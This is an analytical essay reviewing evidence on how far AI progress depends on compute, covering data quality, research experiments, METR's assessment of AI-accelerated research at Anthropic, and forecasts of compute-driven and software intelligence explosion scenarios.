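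The compute needed for rewriting varies. A rewriter with 3 billion parameters uses about 6 billion FLOP to write a token and perhaps as many to read the original, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on that token takes 48 billion. Even if all the text were rewritten, counting this compute would lower a 7.7-fold gain only to about 6-fold. Kang and colleagues used a rewriter with 7 billion parameters. If the model trained on the text has 1 billion, the same calculation reduces their 5- to 10-fold gain to between 2- and 4-fold, unless the text is used to train many models.

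### Tasks for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, developers need tasks that a program can grade. They pay for copies of websites, terminals and file systems in which a model can practise, and pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the suppliers, each have revenue of around $1 billion a year, most of it from AI companies. According to Ho, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including these practice environments. OpenAI was projected to spend $9 billion on research and training compute in 2025, so data is a substantial expense, though smaller than compute.

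These sums show that developers expect the tasks to help, but nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison that measures how much they help in compute-equivalent terms. *It's All Training* reports a related test on pre-training text. Removing the worked reasoning from the synthetic text left multiple-choice scores almost unchanged and lowered scores on open-ended questions from 24.3 to 22.0 per cent. The model had only 600 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in large models.

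Millidge thinks reinforcement learning started to work partly because better text had made models good enough to solve some tasks and earn a first reward. If he is right, the new method depended on the better data, and we can't cleanly separate their contributions. He also compares paying experts to cover one skill after another with the expert systems of earlier decades, which people built by programming in specialists' knowledge by hand. Sutton expects general methods to displace this sort of human knowledge, and Millidge sees the need for it as a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat later.

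### Running out of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that developers would be training on roughly all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a date in the same range. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5× a year. At that rate, the largest datasets would reach 240 trillion tokens, the size of the raw web collection behind DCLM, in about 2027. Filtering reduced that collection to only 3.8 trillion tokens, so good text becomes scarce much earlier.

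Gowtham and colleagues claim that data availability no longer limits training. Their filter keeps 25 per cent more text than DCLM's from the same web crawl, but datasets grow 2.5× a year, so developers would use up the extra text in about three months.

Developers can also repeat their best text. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, used a 6-trillion-token mixture in which higher-quality documents appear more often. But Patel's team reports that training on strictly filtered text dozens of times works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

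Extra compute can push that limit back. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained several models repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and combined their predictions. Together, the models outperformed standard training on the full 73 billion tokens, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold saving in data. They tested this only on mathematical text, and the method uses much more compute per token by design.

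Synthetic text can also extend the supply, but not all of it is useful. DatologyAI found that having a model continue existing web pages was little better than repeating them, while text written to fill gaps in the web's coverage helped much more. As of 2026, it is unclear whether this works at the scale of the largest runs. Patel's team did not test synthetic text and has no particular reason to expect it to fail. The best models have kept improving, but much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from their progress how much useful text is left for pre-training.

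### Data bought with compute and data bought with labour

Even if Millidge is right, compute may have helped produce some of the better data. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model grade 460,000 pages, then spent 6,000 GPU-hours applying a classifier based on those grades to the whole collection. Their experiments on how to process the text took about 80,000 more GPU-hours. These amounts are small compared with the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3, so filtering could probably keep improving even if training compute stopped growing.

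Distillation depends much more on compute because it needs a strong teacher model, and combining many models to get by with less training text also takes a lot of compute. Expert-written questions and practice environments mainly require labour, although the reinforcement learning that uses them takes compute.

Crediting gains to better data instead of better algorithms doesn't change compute's share in the accounting claim, because estimates of algorithmic progress already combine the two. Compute's share changes only where the efficiency estimate includes gains from uncounted compute, such as the compute used to train a teacher model.

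## Evidence from inside AI companies on what algorithmic research needs

Estimates of algorithmic progress also leave out research compute, which developers use for small trials, failed runs and abandoned models. If researchers need those experiments to make discoveries, that supports the claim that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of released models. Developers rarely publish this split, but in September 2026 Anthropic proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that the public should be able to follow how they allocate their compute.

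This spending shows that companies value experiments. It doesn't tell us how much progress would slow without them.

### Why small tests are not enough

Small runs use little compute, but experiments by Khatri and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues showed that they can make the wrong method look better. A careful developer therefore repeats promising tests at larger sizes before committing to a final run. Anthropic has a Science of Scaling team for this. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes the team's work as reducing uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

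The size of each test limits how many a developer can run. Suppose a developer plans a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP and has another 10²⁶ FLOP for research. It can test 100 ideas at 1 per cent of the size of the final run, or 10,000 ideas at 0.01 per cent. If the next final run is five times larger and the research budget stays the same, the developer can run only 20 tests at 1 per cent. Research compute has to grow as fast as training compute to keep the number of tests at 1 per cent constant.

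Companies with less compute are at a disadvantage in algorithmic research because it is harder for them to run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But DeepSeek, which also has far less compute than the American leaders, has produced several methods that other developers now use.

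### Thirty-six innovations and what they cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) measured how much compute researchers used to develop particular methods. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models those two were based on. For each innovation, he added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper, including the ablations. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips for a short time. His examples include the following.

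| Innovation | What it does | Total compute (FLOP) | Chip speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Cuts text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the weights | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | not given |
| Transformer | Network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps numbers in a workable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
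| ZeRO | Splits the memory needed for training across chips | negligible | 50,000 |

All the experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 1/80,000 of the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP. Many of these nine are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could test them without training a whole model, though they might still need a large cluster.

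Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible if nobody could use more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A limit of eight H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, would also have allowed about half. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the total compute grew 2.5× a year (95 per cent interval 1.9× to 3.4×), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1× a year. Performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and a cluster of around 1,000 H100s. That is still a small part of what a leading company owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's total at the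 equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

Barnett's totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, because researchers seldom report their failed attempts. If nine ideas fail for each one that works, and each takes as much compute to test, an innovation takes ten times the compute reported in its paper. The totals also omit the earlier work each paper built on, later tests at larger scale, and everything companies keep secret. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so they may have needed less than they used.

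The count also gives a small improvement to normalisation the same weight as the Transformer. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, two changes produced 88 per cent of the logarithmic gain. One was the Transformer, which took little compute to invent. The other was the Chinchilla correction, and the single model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to confirm it took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, far above a GPT-2-level cap. Even the Transformer needed larger tests before it became the standard. Barnett's evidence therefore suggests that researchers can often find a good idea with little compute, but they may need much more to learn which ideas are worth using in a large model.

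### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of compute falls by 1 per cent relative to wages and companies respond by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. A common formula for research output Y with this property is

Y = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

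L is research labour, K is research compute, and a sets the weight of labour. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and output eventually levels off if only one of them grows. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a).

Suppose the weights are equal and labour grows 100-fold while research compute stays fixed.

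| σ | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0 | none |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double output. The difference matters most if AI systems can supply research labour cheaply. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts disagree wildly about whether a shortage of compute would then hold back progress.

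Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted the formula in two ways. In the baseline version, K is research compute, and the estimate implies that labour and compute are substitutes. In the other version, they adjust research compute for the size of state-of-the-art models, so that K represents the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier, and the estimate implies that labour and compute are complements.

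An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can give both answers. Over several years, the price of compute relative to wages falls to a quarter, and companies use 16 times as much research compute per researcher. A fourfold change in price has produced a sixteenfold change in the ratio of compute to researchers, so σ is 2 (log 16 ÷ log 4). But suppose that frontier models also take 16 times as much compute to train. Each researcher can then run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and the price of each experiment has risen fourfold relative to wages (16 ÷ 4). The ratio of experiments to researchers did not change when the price did, so σ is 0.

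Which version is better depends on how close to full size an experiment must be. The baseline would be right if small models were a perfect guide to large ones, and the other version would be right if they were no guide at all, because researchers would then need tests near the frontier. In scaling experiments, some methods keep their rank across model sizes and others don't, so the truth is somewhere in between. Four companies are also a very small sample. The calculation treats every increase in their compute per researcher as a response to prices, but they may have bought more because investors gave them more money or because they came to believe in scaling.

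### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, published on 5 November 2026. METR examined Anthropic's research between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

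The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that scores had grown at 1.9× the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5× to 2.8×. Considering all the evidence, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised them.

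The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies among the tasks give estimates from 1.1× to 2.9×, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4× when models from other developers are included.

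Much also depends on unreleased models. The technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7×, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one can still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at the old rate.

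The choice of index may matter too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other multi-step tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on progress in advanced mathematics. METR warns that an index of easily graded tasks may exaggerate general improvement, and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also says its estimate could be too low, partly because some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months.

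METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. If the present rate is twice the old one, it would have been about 1.2 times the old one without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The 80 per cent figure is a subjective judgement, and METR could publish only limited evidence for it. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these answers very little weight, because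 employees put little effort into them and a person can work much faster without the company as a whole doing so.

Ryan Greenblatt proposes a stricter measure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He says AI speeds up labour fourfold if it is as useful to the company as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. He thought it very unlikely that the AI Anthropic was using at the time met this standard. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used code records instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output.

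Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Its team did not agree on every point, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

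Anthropic's own figures point to a similar speed-up. The company reported publicly in August that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two. The private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, Brinsa writes, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. This gives some support to the estimate of about 2×, although it comes from the same company's data.

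### A faster rate with the same growth in compute

METR's conclusion about training compute applies only to the change in the rate of progress. Even if compute contributed nothing to the speed-up, it could still account for much of Anthropic's progress each year.

Suppose that training compute used to grow 5× a year and efficiency 3×, so that effective compute grew 15×. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, then effective compute must grow 15², or 225×, a year for the index to rise twice as fast. If training compute still grows 5× a year, efficiency must grow 45×. Compute adds as many points to the index each year as before, but its share of the yearly gain falls from 59 to 30 per cent. If efficiency had been growing 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses, compute's share would fall from 41 to 21 per cent.

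A rate of 45× a year would be faster than nearly all the central estimates from historical records. AI assistance may have produced it, but the number is also a reason to take seriously METR's warning that the index may exaggerate general improvement.

The acceleration is still evidence about whether progress would slow if compute stopped growing. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, partly because progress depends on growing compute. If its estimate is right, developers can speed up progress a great deal without expanding their training runs any faster than before. But the records don't cover a company whose training compute stayed flat, so we cannot infer how fast Anthropic would have improved without any growth.

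Growth in research compute could still speed up even if growth in training compute does not. METR reported only that it saw no shortage of compute for experiments severe enough to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it was not confident of this.

### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published on 28 November, argues that the 80 per cent figure gives AI too much of the credit. Researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He represents this with a formula that he takes from Greenblatt:

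software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This is the case in which σ is 1. If research compute stays fixed, AI must multiply research labour by 3.5 to double the rate of progress, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. If research compute also doubles, AI need only double the labour. The extra labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46 and the extra compute by 1.37, which multiply to 2. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and compute for 45 per cent. If METR's 80 per cent is split in the same proportions, AI accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration, research compute for 36 per cent, and other causes for the remaining 20 per cent.

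Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. A company buys compute for experiments until the next unit costs as much as it is worth. When AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have more ideas to test, so each unit of compute becomes more valuable. Under Tadepalli's formula, if the price of compute stays constant, the company does best by doubling its research compute too.

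The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. Anthropic can get more research compute only by acquiring chips or by diverting them from training and serving customers, and either may become more expensive as it takes more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's answer that AI's share would reach 80 per cent only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Anthropic would then have increased its research compute by less than a third of the amount that would be best at a constant price. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because leading companies allocate compute so carefully.

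He also doubts that labour's exponent should be higher than 0.55. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, the exponents should match the shares of spending, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that companies spend less on staff than on research compute. Setting the exponents to match would lower AI's share further. The interviews also give his view some support. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

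METR and Tadepalli may be splitting the credit for the same gain differently. In the example where labour and research compute both double, Anthropic would have had no reason to buy the extra compute without AI, so removing AI would remove the entire speed-up. Keeping the AI but freezing research compute would leave a rate of 1.46 times the old one, which removes a little over half of the speed-up. The freeze would remove more if labour and compute are complements. With σ at 0.5 and the same weights, for example, the rate would be 1.38 times the old one. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute because that compute became useful only once AI was available. If so, both could be right, and Tadepalli's figure would be the better guide to what happens if research compute stops growing.

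To test his argument, we would need to know how fast Anthropic's research compute grew before and after October 2025. If the growth rate did not change, his explanation fails. McCandlish promised in early November that Anthropic would publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. Figures for research compute would be the most useful thing that analysis could include.

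## What follows for forecasts and for automated AI research

If compute drives AI progress, we can forecast AI progress by forecasting compute. Compute is easier to forecast than algorithmic innovation because companies plan chips and data centres years ahead. A forecaster extrapolates training compute, multiplies it by the expected algorithmic progress to get effective compute, and then estimates capability from effective compute.

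If training compute keeps growing 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute will grow 15× a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Growth of 15× a year would then add about 17.6 points a year (15 × log₁₀ 15). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the forecast is somewhat high but in the right range.

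We can also convert points into task length. The futurist Ramez Naam, in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 17.6 points a year, the horizon doubles every 3.4 months, and at 14 points, every 4.3 months. METR's measurements give a doubling time of four to seven months. These figures come from many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

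### Cotra, Davidson and direct extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra used this approach in her 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated the training compute needed for a transformative AI system from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then projected when developers could afford that much compute as hardware became cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. Her median date was around 2050. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho cites the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that this date was more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress. Ho thinks her current estimate is probably in the 2030s.

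The assumed rate of algorithmic progress matters so much because it compounds. Over ten years, 1.4× a year produces a 29-fold gain, while 3× a year produces a 59,000-fold gain.

Tom Davidson, now at the research organisation Forethought, extended the approach in 2023. In his model, AI systems take over more of the work of AI research as effective compute grows, and their research raises effective compute further. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a LessWrong post summarising the model, reports his prediction that AI would probably contribute to AI research somewhat before it contributed to the broader economy. Both models depend on an estimate of how much effective compute it takes to automate human work, which nobody can measure in advance.

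By 2026 forecasters could extrapolate capability directly, which avoids the uncertain estimates of training compute and algorithmic progress. The scenario *AI 2027* forecast that by July 2026 the best models would complete tasks of about 11 hours with 80 per cent reliability. Naam applied the five-point rule to recent index scores and got about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Compute grew throughout the years the capability trend covers, so anyone who extends the trend assumes that compute will keep growing or that its growth doesn't matter.

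Index scores are also hard to convert into useful work. OpenAI published data on how often its models completed internal research tasks without human help. According to Naam, the models completed 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and the task length at 80 per cent reliability was about 15 minutes. That is a sixteenth of the 4 hours he calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol. He acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, so we shouldn't read much into the exact ratio, but a forecaster who cares about automated research should put more weight on OpenAI's figure.

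### How long compute can keep growing

Four things could slow the growth of training compute: the supply of chips, the length of training runs, money, and the power and building sites for data centres. As of late 2026, there is no clear sign that growth in chip supply has slowed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3× a year, doubling every seven months. Training compute at the frontier has grown faster, at 5× a year, partly because training runs have become about 1.4× longer each year. Without the longer runs, it would have grown about 3.6× a year, close to the growth rate of computing capacity.

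Training runs can't keep getting longer for many more years, because a developer who starts a run mostly commits to the methods available at the time. For a given finish date, starting earlier adds compute but means using older methods. If methods improve 3× a year and the cluster stays the same size, the best length for a run is 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by starting later.

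Money is a looser limit for now, but it tightens quickly. The cost of frontier training runs has been rising by 3.5× a year, while Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of AI companies' revenue at around 3×, with exceptions such as Anthropic. Investors cover much of the difference. The policy scenario *AI 2040*, as Forethought describes it, takes training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, a millionfold increase, or about 4.6× a year for nine years. If a dollar buys 49 per cent more computation each year, as Epoch AI estimates it has recently, the cost of a run would rise about 28,000-fold, from $100 million, say, to nearly $3 trillion. Developers could afford this only if AI had already made the economy much larger. Otherwise they would be "running out of GDP", as Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, puts it.

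Power and construction are harder to judge. The number of chips in large training runs has grown about 1.7× a year. At that rate, the largest runs would need ten times as much power in a little over four years, even if each chip used no more electricity than today's. Power plants and grid connections often take years to build. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth in three years. Because developers plan these sites well ahead, cancellations now would mostly reduce the compute available in later years.

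Training also competes with other uses of the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company could therefore keep buying chips at the same rate but expand its training runs more slowly.

### What a slowdown would do

Suppose the growth of training compute falls from 5× to 2× a year. The effect on progress depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on growing compute (the dependence claim). If algorithmic progress doesn't rely on it at all, methods keep improving 3× a year and effective compute grows 6× a year instead of 15×. On a logarithmic scale, growth falls by 34 per cent (1 − ln 6/ln 15).

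At the other extreme, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth. The logarithmic growth rate of compute falls to 43 per cent of its old value (ln 2/ln 5), so methods improve by 3^0.43, or 1.6×, a year. Effective compute then grows 3.2× a year, and its logarithmic growth rate falls by 57 per cent.

The ablation experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest a case in between. Forethought reports figures from an earlier version of that study. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. The third row below therefore assumes that roughly half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute.

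| Algorithmic progress | Methods improve per year | Effective compute grows per year | Fall in logarithmic growth | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3× | 15× | none | 2.6 years |
| Independent of compute | 3× | 6× | 34% | 3.9 years |
| Half dependent on compute | 2.2× | 4.4× | 45% | 4.7 years |
| Proportional to compute growth | 1.6× | 3.2× | 57% | 5.9 years |

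The third row may be too optimistic because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from a single invention, the Transformer. Forethought notes that progress at constant compute looks far slower without it.

For this kind of forecast, whether algorithmic progress depends on compute can matter more than its share of past gains. If algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth, the slowdown is 57 per cent whatever that share was. The share matters only if algorithmic progress is independent of compute growth. In that case, the slowdown would be 34 per cent if methods improve 3× a year, 23 per cent at 10× and 45 per cent at 1.5×.

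Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the proportional case. In their model, investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, and they derive the rule

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

where each growth rate is logarithmic. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months while compute grows 5× a year, it would double only every 16 months once compute grew 2× a year. Six more doublings, enough to get from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks, would take about eight years instead of three and a half.

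Their own forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. They project that models would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The delay is shorter for 50 per cent reliability, because models reach any given task length sooner at that lower standard, so more of the progress they need happens before compute growth slows.

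This is a large delay to infer from a short record. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which fits the rule, but any two things that grow steadily over the same years will appear proportional. More recently, METR judged that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since late 2025 without faster growth in training compute, which would not happen if the time horizon depended strictly on the size of training runs, though spending on research compute may have sped up. The model also rules out AI systems continuing to accelerate AI research without more hardware, so we need other evidence to judge whether they could.

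### When AI does the research on fixed hardware

In a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems improve their own algorithms and training data faster and faster while the stock of chips stays the same. Better methods let the same chips do more research, which leads to still better methods. Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

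The outcome in most models depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do each month is proportional to algorithmic efficiency. With r equal to 1, doubling all past research doubles efficiency. The AI researchers then work twice as fast on a task that is twice as large, so the next doubling takes exactly as long as the last. More generally, each doubling of cumulative research takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next three take:

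| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 9.1 months | 11.2 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.3 | 4.9 months | 4.0 months | 3.2 months |

This is why 1 is the threshold. Below it, progress continues but keeps slowing down. With r at 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 32 months, which can't happen. One practical obstacle is that developers have to train each new model before it can do research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, however large the improvements. On fixed hardware, a developer could shorten the rounds by using less compute for each training run, but that would use up some of the efficiency gains. Progress could still be extremely fast.

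Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research inputs, such as staff and research compute. Cunningham and colleagues use 3× a year for both, which gives an r of 1. Ho's best guess of 10× a year for efficiency would raise r to 2.1. Ho reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1 and that some rely on the older figure of 3×.

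### Why scale-dependence inflates r

These estimates of r come from a period when training runs were growing, so they include gains that scale-dependent innovations produced only as compute grew. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay roughly constant after each discovery and much of that gain would never appear, so the estimates are too high for that case.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the error is small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better methods in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company measures a gain of about 3×. To measure the gain on fixed hardware, it should instead test the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute it used in 2025.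 If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain is 2.5×.

The difference is small because training compute only tripled between the two models. The company also compares its new methods with the previous year's, which already include the Transformer, so it doesn't count the Transformer's growing advantage as new progress. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress this way every few months.

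But even a small correction could decide the outcome. Replacing 3× with 2.5× lowers r by about a sixth (ln 2.5/ln 3 = 0.83), so an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 1.0. Published estimates that cover many years need a larger correction. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues' rates of 2.5× a year at frontier scale and 1.5× at small scale. If research inputs grow 3× a year, r is 0.83 at the first rate and 0.37 at the second.

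Testing each year's methods at the previous year's scale also can't show whether researchers would have discovered them without larger runs. Forethought suggests that growing compute makes some algorithms easier to notice, because their advantage becomes large enough to show up even in a badly designed experiment. If so, discoveries would become rarer on fixed hardware, and Davidson's correction would not account for this. But Forethought also thinks scale-dependence could make an explosion more likely later. If each new scale makes a new set of algorithms useful, automated researchers using runs of 10³² FLOP might find many that are useless at 10²⁷.

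Ho takes the bottleneck more seriously than Davidson does, and thinks very fast progress would be hard without larger training runs. He asks why, if researchers could find large gains at constant compute, they haven't already done so. Josephson draws a similar conclusion from his team's work on compute-dependent advances.

Ho thinks an explosion is unlikely, but gives about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would improve efficiency roughly 100,000-fold within a year. The bottleneck may matter less if most progress comes from better data, since AI systems might be able to build better practice environments without larger training runs.

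### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

AI systems don't yet do all AI research, so an r above 1 would not by itself mean that progress is accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to the present, when people and AI systems work together. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

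If AI did all the research, and the amount it did rose in proportion to efficiency, the last two terms would multiply to 1 and the condition would be r > 1. For current conditions, the researchers set r at 1 and the last term at 6.5, the number of index points gained per e-fold rise in compute. For the condition to hold, the middle term must be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each additional index point must make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so switching from one to the other would have had to make Anthropic's research that much more productive.

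Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point in a model's score actually raises productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is 9 per cent a point when spread over 16 points (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

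This conclusion depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, because that rate affects r. Research inputs grow 3× a year throughout the table.

| Algorithmic progress per year | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | over 40% |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's guess of 10× a year, 9 per cent would be enough. However, the 9 per cent estimate is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it describes the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. Inputs may also be growing faster than 3× a year now that companies use so much compute to run AI researchers, which would lower r. But 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point.

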